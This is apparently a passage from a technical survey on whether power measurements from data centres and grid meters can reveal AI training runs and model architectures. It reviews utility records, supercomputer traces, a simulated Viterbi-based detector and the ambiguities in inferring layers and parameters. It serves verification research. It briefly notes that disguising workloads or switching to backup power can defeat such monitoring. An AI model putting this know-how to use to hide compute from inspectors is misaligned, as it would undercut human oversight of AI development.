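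Meta also reported power fluctuations on the order of tens of megawatts in its paper on Llama 3. It attributed them to exchanges between GPUs, pauses to save the model's state, and the start or end of a whole job. The exchanges alone would probably produce a somewhat smaller swing. The 16,384 accelerators of the main configuration had a combined rated power of 11.5 megawatts, so an 80% drop during communication, which *EasyRider* reports for the H100, would be about 9 megawatts. Ontiveros and colleagues put the cluster's total computing capacity at 24,000 H100s and 30 megawatts, so a swing of 20 or 30 megawatts would require almost everything in it to stop.

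### A year of readings from the grid

The most detailed site record comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025, its staff noticed that the power on a transmission line was swinging by 10 to 15 megawatts. The swings seemed to start when another line went out of service, so they looked like a sign of an unstable grid.

Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the oscillations to a 100-megawatt data centre whose power was rising and falling 0.40 times a second. Its power had also oscillated before the outage, but the oscillations had paused shortly beforehand, so the outage looked like the cause. The outage had only rerouted the data centre's power onto the line that staff were watching.

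The utility's recorders sample voltage and current 4,800 times a second and convert them into 60 power estimates a second, of which the team used 30. They also looked back over about a year of data, to when the data centre first drew power in June 2024. Its rhythm had changed several times:

| Period | Basic frequency | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to early September 2024 | 0.7 Hz | 1.4 s |
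| Most common pattern, seen in late 2024 and in 2025 | 0.2 Hz | 5 s |
| Mid-2025, including the outage | 0.4 Hz | 2.5 s |

Each pattern lasted at least several days, as one would expect from a site that runs one long training job after another. All three frequencies also lie in the range that Choukse and colleagues found. However, Mishra and colleagues did not learn what the data centre was computing or how many accelerators it had, so the link to training is an inference.

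Other equipment can produce similar rhythms. Mughees and colleagues list chillers and pumps that switch on and off together, as well as systems that limit power, among the possible sources of variation between 0.1 and 1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues describe an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in an A100's power-management circuit, a range that includes the frequency of the Virginia swings. This oscillation is unlikely to explain the swings, though, because different accelerators should oscillate out of step and largely cancel out. If 50,000 accelerators shared 100 megawatts and each swung independently by its full power, the total would typically swing by less than half a megawatt. Something must have coordinated the load, and a shared training job is the most obvious candidate.

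Kimpson and colleagues expect the frequency of a controller's oscillation to drift slowly. The 0.2 Hz line drifted in December 2024 but stayed steady in 2025, and Mishra and colleagues question whether the oscillations in those two periods had the same cause. A training job's cadence can also drift, so a drifting line doesn't rule out training.

Even if all three rhythms came from training, the changes could reflect a new batch size or number of accelerators as easily as a new architecture. The size of the swing is just as ambiguous. If accelerators use about half of a full site's power, and their power drops by 80% when they communicate, a job that occupies the whole site would swing by about 40 megawatts. A swing of 10 to 15 megawatts could come from a job on about a third of the site, or from a larger job with power smoothing.

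The harmonics contain some further information. Mishra and colleagues found clear second and third harmonics of the 0.40 Hz line. Suppose that power is high while the accelerators compute and low for a fraction d of each iteration while they communicate. The second harmonic is then weaker than the first line by the factor

|cos(πd)|

If the second harmonic is 81% as strong as the first line, the pause takes up a fifth of the iteration (or four-fifths, which would be very inefficient). An observer at the grid could therefore learn something about the phases within an iteration, the third rung of the ladder. The length of the pause depends on the network connections and on how much communication the software overlaps with computing, so measuring it is still far from counting the layers.

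Mishra and colleagues used estimates that can show rhythms only up to 15 Hz, and their analysis of the whole year concentrated on rhythms below 1 Hz. The recorders' original samples would be frequent enough to capture the estimated layer rhythms of a run like Llama 3's, but the team did not look for those rhythms.

### Faster oscillations and their causes

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) lists 19 published field observations of the electrical behaviour of large computing sites. Most describe grid faults that made sites disconnect. Only three are long records or episodes of oscillation, and only one of these, the 0.40 Hz cycle in Virginia, came from the rhythm of the load itself.

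The other two came from electrical equipment. The first is the 14.7 Hz oscillation in Virginia, which the site's owner traced to the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies. The second appeared in a Meta data centre in 2017, when the servers' power supplies interacted with the building's electrical network. Instruments at a switchboard and in a rack recorded it at 49 and 71 Hz. An 11 Hz variation in power produces current at these frequencies, which are 11 Hz below and above the 60 Hz mains frequency.

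Anyone who looks for layers in a rack or facility record would have to rule out such causes first, since a line at 49 Hz could easily be mistaken for the rhythm of a layer. The 14.7 Hz oscillation arose in the uninterruptible power supplies, so it never had to pass through the rack power supplies, which weaken fast variations. It is therefore not evidence that fast signals from the chips can reach the grid. Mughees and colleagues expect training to produce rhythms of 20 to 40 Hz, because exchanges between accelerators may recur every 25 to 50 milliseconds, but no published site record confirms this.

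Better records may soon exist, because utilities have begun to limit fast variations in power. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, allows a site's power to vary by at most 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and by at most 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 Hz. The company evaluates the spectrum in steps of 0.1 Hz. Checking the second limit takes more than 110 readings a second, and the frequencies it covers include the estimated 30 Hz rhythm of backward passes in the Llama 3 run.

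An observer would need a much more sensitive instrument to detect layers than the utility needs to check this limit. In the rough estimate for the Llama 3 run, the layer ripple was 46 kilowatts before the power supplies smooth it and 1.2 kilowatts afterwards. The limit is more than 50 times the larger figure, so the operator of such a site could ignore it as far as layer ripple is concerned.

An inspector may also be unable to tell from a meter at the grid connection whether a site is computing at all. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia switched from the grid to backup supplies after a single fault. Backup supplies can keep computers running while the computers' consumption disappears from the grid's records. Cheerla notes that a site that switches to backup power can look identical, at the grid connection, to one that reduces its work. An agreement that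 relies on a facility meter would therefore also need meters on the generators and batteries.

### Ten readings a second on up to 64 accelerators

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides much better documented traces, from a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. Each of the supercomputer's GPU servers contains four H100s and two CPUs. The laboratory's researchers read the power of the chips through software every 0.1 seconds and added up the readings from all the servers in a job. The totals leave out fans, network equipment and losses in the power supplies, which a rack meter would include.

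Vercellino and colleagues ran two training jobs repeatedly on up to 16 servers. One fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, and the other trained the image generator Stable Diffusion. After about three minutes of loading and preparation, the power of the language-model job fluctuated rapidly, with occasional periods of low activity. They attribute the fluctuations to the job alternating between computing on the GPUs and moving data between chips.

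The image generator's trace looked quite different, with power on 16 servers varying between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, especially when the job stopped training to test the model by generating images. The two traces are easy to tell apart, but largely because the jobs tested their models differently. A developer could change the timing of these tests without changing the network.

The standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers in both jobs. This is direct evidence that the servers' power rises and falls together, because going from 2 to 16 servers would increase the standard deviation only 2.8-fold, rather than eightfold, if each server's power varied independently. The evidence concerns slow changes, however, because the standard deviation covers the whole session, including tests of the model that last many seconds.

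The accelerators in the language-model job might also have run each layer at the same time, because the job split the weights among all of them, as in fully sharded data parallelism. But readings 0.1 seconds apart are too infrequent to show whether they did.

The main records compare as follows:

| Record | Measuring point | Readings per second | Accelerators | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choukse and colleagues | Racks | Not stated, but more than six | Not stated | One large training job |
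| Gan and Ranganathan | Cluster | Not stated | Tens of thousands | Large synchronised training jobs |
| Mishra and colleagues | Grid connection | 30 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vercellino and colleagues | Software counters in the servers | 10 | 4 to 64 | Fine-tuning a language model, training an image generator |

Vercellino and colleagues also used a simulation to estimate the power of entire data centres. For a 10-megawatt site with about 2,840 servers, they generated a list of jobs from the usage statistics of an AI laboratory in Shanghai, assigned each job one of the measured traces, and added up the traces in one-minute steps over a simulated year. The simulated power never exceeded about 7.3 megawatts, because even a busy server seldom reaches its rated power.

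The simulation can help determine how large a grid connection to build, but it cannot test whether a network's details can be detected in a site's total power. Its one-minute steps are too long to show individual iterations. The simulated site also runs between 2,500 and 10,000 jobs a day, and a job on 16 servers takes up less than 0.6% of the site. A site that devotes most of its accelerators to a single run would behave very differently.

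Routine logs from operating data centres are often no faster. The cloud company Nebius supplied rack-meter readings at intervals of 20 seconds and one minute for the experiment in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026). The Ohio Supercomputer Center logs 74 rack-level distribution units every 30 seconds, according to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026). The Llama 3 run completed almost five iterations in 30 seconds.

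Rack readings can also be inaccurate. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstate consumption, so they correct the readings with sensors in the panels that each feed several racks. An inspector who used the uncorrected readings to estimate the amount of computing would get too high a figure. The error would matter less for finding the iteration cadence, which depends on when the power changes.

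### Recognising programs on a supercomputer

Operators of shared supercomputers sometimes want to know what their users are running, partly to catch misuse. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tested whether power readings could show this. They recorded the power of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific benchmark programs, and could identify particular programs with precision and recall of up to 95%. A rack's total power can therefore be enough to recognise a program if the observer has already recorded the power drawn by that program.

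In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) grouped more than 60,000 jobs from the Summit supercomputer by the shape of their power traces. They then trained a classifier to decide whether a new job resembled one of these groups or none of them. Their method starts with a power trace for each job, so it does not have to separate jobs that run at the same time.

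A rack or facility meter provides no such separation. Suppose an observer has recordings of 20 programs, and five different ones are running behind the meter. There are 15,504 possible combinations, even before considering when each program started and how many servers it uses. The operator's job schedule would remove most of this uncertainty. An inspector might be able to demand the schedule, but someone trying to steal an architecture usually wouldn't have it.

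Recognising a program is also much easier than recovering an unknown architecture, because the classifier only has to choose from a closed set of known programs. Their traces can differ for reasons unrelated to layers, such as a long start-up phase or regular pauses to save data. A classifier like Karimi's can detect a new kind of job when it matches no known group, but this does not show what the job computes.

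A mismatch between a declared training run and an earlier recording would not prove that the network is different. A classifier trained on Llama 3 only from the run on 16,384 accelerators could easily have classified the run on 8,192, which had much longer iterations, as a new program.

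## Simulated facility meters and the ambiguity of a total

No facility-meter recording of a known training run appears to be public, so researchers have tested detectors on simulated sites. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues generated artificial power traces for a site, passed them through a simulated meter, and counted how often a detector found the iteration cadence of a large training run.

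### The simulated site

The training model comes from research on the electricity grid. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, wanted to know whether the power swings of large data centres could set off oscillations across a whole region. Their model has only two phases, computing at high power and exchanging gradients at low power. Iteration i lasts

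Tᵢ = 1 / (f₀ · (1 + ξᵢ))

where f₀ is the run's basic cadence and ξᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so the length of an iteration typically varies by about 10%. Each run has its own f₀ between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The high phase takes up 55% to 80% of the iteration, and power then drops by an average of 30%. Small random fluctuations occur within each phase.

Ko and Zhu based the range for f₀ on grid reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz, and the phase lengths on measurements of GPUs. They could check the results only qualitatively, because operators keep site measurements secret. The simulated traces had much the same shape as published traces from Google and from racks, though not the same frequencies. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta also told Ko and Zhu that the behaviour matched their experience.

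Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the cadence. In iteration i the cadence is f₀·gᵢ, where

gᵢ − 1 = 0.98 · (gᵢ₋₁ − 1) + εᵢ

Each iteration keeps 98% of the previous one's deviation from normal and adds a small random change εᵢ. A slowdown therefore persists for around 50 iterations, as it might when a chip overheats or a network link is congested. This drift moves the line in the spectrum, while the random differences ξᵢ only blur it.

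The main run shares the site with eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. Ko and Zhu call its 90% share of the AI work's peak power an educated estimate. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* points out that a model with a fixed number of jobs leaves out the variation caused by jobs starting and stopping.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated the same site with inference in place of the main run. In their model, inference has no regular cycle, but its power fluctuates strongly at frequencies between 0.1 and 4 Hz and jumps briefly when a new prompt arrives. Inference power varies more than training power in the frequency range the detector searches, but the variation is spread across the range instead of forming a spectral line.

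### Following a drifting line

The detector cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and computes the spectrum of each between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, in steps of a sixteenth of a hertz. It then looks for the best path through the 36 spectra, choosing one frequency step kⱼ in each piece j. The score of a path is

V = (1/36) · [Σⱼ L(kⱼ, j) − Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here L(k, j) is the logarithm of the power at step k in piece j, relative to the median in that piece. The second sum subtracts one point for every step that the path moves up or down. A path can follow a strong line as it drifts and still score well. In noise, the strongest frequency jumps from piece to piece, so a path either loses points by jumping or passes through weak frequencies. The Viterbi algorithm, which engineers have used to track submarines by sonar, finds the highest-scoring path without trying every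 path.

The detector reports training if V exceeds a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1% of traces without the main run would trigger a false alarm. It found every training run when the cadence drifted with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of runs at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test that looks for a line at a fixed frequency found 98% of runs when there was no drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. These drifts are large compared with the 1% to 2% daily variation in the Llama 3 run's speed, so the tracker should have plenty of margin if the rest of the model is realistic.

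The percentages come from 200 traces of each kind. The false-alarm rate is especially rough, because a 1% rate corresponds to two traces.

A simple meter works if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. The detection rate fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with a one-second averaging window, because averaging over a full second cancels a 1 Hz cycle. Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast cycles before sampling, so they appear at false, lower frequencies where the tracker can still find them. A meter that did filter them out would need about 3.4 readings a second.

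The standard simulation assumes that power supplies and other equipment pass the power swings on unchanged. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues added equipment that removed at least 90% of the signal around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, and the detection rate dropped to between 45% and 63%. They did not model storage large enough to flatten the load completely.

### What the simulation leaves out

Every trace in the study is synthetic, so the 96% applies to a simulated data centre. Ko and Zhu treat a site as a scaled-up GPU with some random variation, which assumes that the accelerators' power swings line up. Records from real sites support this assumption for whole iterations. The model of inference has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and did not check it against measurements. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a method that learns from measured traces how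 servers switch between reading prompts, generating text and idling, and then combines simulated servers into racks and facilities. Traces made that way would be a better test of the false-alarm rate.

A regular cycle can also come from loads other than training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of non-training load, including an oscillating power controller and inference requests arriving in a steady rhythm. Classifiers that combined the tracker's score with other features mislabelled at least 97% of these traces as training. Deliberately disguising a workload can also make detection less reliable.

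The model does not represent individual layers. Each phase is a single power level with random noise, and the simulation advances in steps of 50 milliseconds, during which an accelerator in the Llama 3 run could complete three forward passes of a layer. Other grid models make the same simplification. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) assigns a constant power to each of forward passes, backward passes, recomputation and idling, on the grounds that fluctuations lasting milliseconds hardly affect the grid. This is reasonable for studying generators, but such models cannot show whether a facility meter reveals an architecture.

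The range of cadences is also too narrow. A run with six-second iterations has a cadence of about 0.16 Hz, below both the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz range of the simulated runs and the slightly wider band that the detector searches. The most common rhythm in the year-long Virginia record, 0.2 Hz, is also outside that band. Some harmonics of a 0.16 Hz line, starting at 0.32 Hz, lie inside the detector's band, but the study did not test whether the tracker would find them. If it did, an observer might mistake the 0.32 Hz harmonic for the cadence and conclude that the iterations were half their true length.

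Searching at lower frequencies requires longer recordings. A 16-second piece holds 16 iterations at 1 Hz, but fewer than three if each iteration lasts six seconds. To hold 16 six-second iterations, each piece would have to be about 100 seconds long, and a five-minute recording would then give only five overlapping pieces. An inspector should have little trouble recording for longer, because large training runs last for weeks.

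### What the cadence determines

Suppose that the meter does show the cadence, and that the observer also knows the number of accelerators G and the number of operations R that each performs per second. At six operations per parameter per token, the iteration time T then gives

N · B = G · R · T / 6

where N is the number of active parameters (those that the network uses for each token) and B is the number of tokens per iteration. For the Llama 3 run, the product is about 6.8 × 10¹⁸. Many different networks fit this result equally well:

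| Active parameters | Tokens per iteration | Iteration time |
|---|---|---|
| 810 billion | 8.4 million | 6.2 s |
| 405 billion (Llama 3) | 16.8 million | 6.2 s |
| 203 billion | 33.6 million | 6.2 s |
| 37 billion | 184 million | 6.2 s |

Halving the number of parameters and doubling the number of tokens leaves the cadence unchanged. In mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters can differ even more at the same cadence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes two models with 35 and 37 billion parameters in total, the first of which uses nearly seven times as many for each token. With seven times as many tokens per iteration, the second would have about the same cadence as the first on the same hardware, if both ran equally efficiently.

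Measuring energy as well as time does not remove the ambiguity. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power of 1,788 fine-tuning runs, most of them on four GPUs, ten times a second. The energy of one iteration closely followed

E = c₁ · N · B + c₂ · S · B + c₃

where S is the number of tokens in a sequence and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on the hardware and the type of network. The largest part of the computation again depends on the product of parameters and tokens. The power level gives little extra help, because a larger network or batch raises a GPU's power only until the GPU nears its limit. Beyond that point, as Wang and colleagues found, extra work mostly makes the run take longer.

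The second term could in principle separate N from B. It represents the comparisons between tokens in attention, which depend on the number and width of the layers rather than the number of parameters. But these comparisons are only about 4% of the computation in the Llama 3 run. A network with the same number of layers, half the parameters and twice the tokens would take only about 1.7% longer per iteration, which is no larger than the daily variation in speed.

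The gradient exchange is a more promising clue, because its duration depends on the total number of parameters and not on the number of tokens. In the Llama 3 run, each accelerator had to send about 6.3 gigabytes per iteration, which takes 0.13 seconds at 400 gigabits a second. A neural network half the size would need 0.06 seconds. An observer who measured the pause precisely could tell the two apart if they knew the interconnect's speed and the software did not overlap part of the exchange with computation. With a meter that takes ten readings a second, the difference is shorter than the gap between two readings, though the observer could average over many iterations.

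The product N·B is itself uncertain, because the operation rate R depends on more than the chip:

- **The arrangement of layers.** *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) compares networks with similar numbers of total and active parameters and the same batch size. The rearranged networks needed 30.5% to 35% fewer GPU-hours. An observer who assumed the original network's operation rate would underestimate the product by the same percentage.
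- **Recomputation.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again in the backward pass. If the whole forward pass runs twice, each parameter takes part in eight operations per token instead of six, and an observer who used the usual formula would overestimate the product by a third.
- **The number format.** Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. The developers of the coding model Composer 2 trained it partly in an 8-bit format, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), while many others use 16 bits.

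### What a layer rhythm would add

A line at the frequency of the layers would add a second equation. With n active parameters per layer, b tokens per micro-batch and k accelerators sharing each layer, a forward pass takes

t = 2 · n · b / (k · R)

The observer now knows one more number but has three more unknowns. The same 16-millisecond rhythm could come from any of these combinations, at 400 trillion operations a second per accelerator:

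| Parameters per layer | Tokens per micro-batch | Accelerators sharing a layer | Layers in a network of 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 billion (Llama 3) | 8,192 | 8 | 126 |
| 1.6 billion | 16,384 | 8 | 252 |
| 1.6 billion | 8,192 | 4 | 252 |
| 0.4 billion | 8,192 | 1 | 1,008 |

Dividing the iteration time by the time for one forward and one backward pass seems a more direct way to count layers. For the Llama 3 run, 6.2 seconds divided by 49 milliseconds is about 127, which is almost exactly the right answer of 126 layers. This is a coincidence. The division gives the number of pairs of passes that each accelerator performs in an iteration, which is

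Q = L · m / p

where L is the number of layers, m the number of micro-batches and p the number of pipeline stages. Llama 3's main configuration happened to have 16 micro-batches and 16 stages, which cancel. In other runs they do not:

| Run | Pairs of passes per accelerator (Q) | Actual number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators | 126 | 126 |
| Llama 3 on 8,192 accelerators | 252 | 126 |
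| DeepSeek-V3 | About 458 | 61 |

An observer who assumed Q was the number of layers would conclude that the first two runs trained different networks and that DeepSeek-V3 was far deeper than Llama 3.

Developers change the layout for practical reasons, mainly to fit a network into memory. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports on three networks trained on the same 256 servers. The 100-billion-parameter network ran in four pipeline stages and the 220-billion-parameter network in eight. The larger network also recomputed more of each layer during the backward pass. With full recomputation, a backward pass would take about three times as long as a forward pass, rather than twice as long. A clear recording could reveal this, but from a total that shows only a single line, an observer could not distinguish it from the effect of a larger layer.

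The repeating unit might also be more than one layer. The networks in the layer-rearrangement study mix Mamba-2 (an alternative to attention), attention, ordinary feed-forward layers and mixtures of experts. If such a network repeats a group of several layers, its strongest rhythm might repeat once per group. The observer would then need to resolve the pattern inside each group to count its layers.

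### Identical traces from different work

Even a perfect recording of one accelerator does not always identify the work behind it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues write the power of a chip as

P(t) = r(t) · F(t) + P₀(t)

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy per operation and P₀ the power that the chip draws for everything else. A meter shows only P, so different combinations of r and F can leave exactly the same trace. For example, an accelerator that performs 200 trillion operations a second at 1.1 picojoules each uses 220 watts for arithmetic, and so does one that performs 100 trillion at 2.2 picojoules. These energies are realistic. On an A100, the team measured a range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation for 16-bit matrix multiplication, mostly depending on the numbers in the matrices.

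Adding up the power of many machines creates further ambiguity. Seven megawatts could come from 10,000 accelerators at 700 watts or 14,000 at 500 watts. Two identical jobs with six-second iterations, running exactly three seconds apart, would produce a total that repeats every three seconds, like a single job with three-second iterations. Separate jobs would normally drift out of this alignment, so a long recording would probably show that there were two.

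Exact matches like these should rarely happen by accident, because the traces would have to agree at every moment. Kimpson and colleagues also note that real chips cannot vary their energy per operation and background power arbitrarily. But their result means that no method can infer a unique workload from a power trace without further assumptions.

### Narrowing the candidates

An observer can also use further assumptions, some of them good. For example, the table of layer rhythms includes a network with 1,008 layers, which anyone familiar with current language models would dismiss as implausible.

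Conventions narrow the choice considerably. A conventional dense transformer with L layers of width d has roughly 12·L·d² parameters. In the six K2-Horizon models, the width is between 53 and 114 times the number of layers, and in Llama 3 it is 130 times. Suppose that an observer somehow knows that a network has 405 billion parameters, and assumes that its proportions lie in this range and its width is a multiple of 1,024. Only five candidates remain:

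| Width | Layers |
|---|---|
| 12,288 | 224 |
| 13,312 | 190 |
| 14,336 | 164 |
| 15,360 | 143 |
| 16,384 (Llama 3) | 126 |

A layer rhythm might then narrow the candidates to two or three, if the observer also knew the micro-batch size and the layout. The time per layer would differ by 14% to 17% from one candidate to the next, which is only slightly more than the uncertainty in the estimates for the Llama 3 run.

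Developers often copy one another more directly. Three of the K2-Horizon models have the same width and the same numbers of layers and attention heads as published models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Composer 2 started as Kimi K2.5, a published model, and was trained further. Anyone who knew the source model would know most of the architecture without measuring anything.

Very large batches waste computation because each additional token improves the network less, which limits the plausible batch size. In a formula that Kimpson and colleagues use, the progress per token is proportional to 1/(B + B_noise), where B_noise is a batch size that depends on the network and the data. A batch three times as large as B_noise therefore needs twice as many tokens for the same progress as a batch equal to B_noise. This makes the 184 million tokens in the cadence table look unlikely for a network with 37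 billion active parameters, since DeepSeek-V3 used about 63 million. But real runs have used batches of both 17 and 63 million tokens, and that range alone leaves the number of active parameters uncertain by almost a factor of four.

An observer who knows the hardware can also simulate candidate runs and compare their iteration times with the measured one. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such simulators on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The faster one, Calculon, took 1.8 milliseconds per configuration and was off by about 9% on average. The other, vTrain, was off by about 2% after the researchers calibrated it with ten measured configurations of the same model. At Calculon's speed, an observer could test a million combinations of network, batch size and layout in half an hour.

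Most of the work would be choosing among the candidates that match the measured cadence. If the predicted cadences of a million candidates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.05 and 3 Hz, about 43,000 would lie within 9% of the measured value and about 9,000 within 2%. A match would also be weak evidence about the details inside an iteration. vTrain predicted the total time well, but Dong and colleagues found that its estimates of the time lost waiting for communication had an average error of 136%, where the maximum possible is 200%.

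Counting information gives the same limit. An observer who measures a cadence to within 1% can distinguish about 200 values between 0.05 and 3 Hz, which is 7.7 bits. That could be enough to pick one run out of a short list, but the layer sequence of a 100-layer network contains 230 bits, and nearly all of them would have to come from prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge is least useful for designs that depart from convention. One of the K2-Horizon models has a new component, mixture-of-value attention, that applies the idea of experts to part of the attention calculation. Together with ordinary experts, it lets the model nearly match a dense one with seven times as many active parameters. An observer might correctly conclude from the cadence that the network does little work per token, but would have no reason to think of a component that observers did not yet know about.
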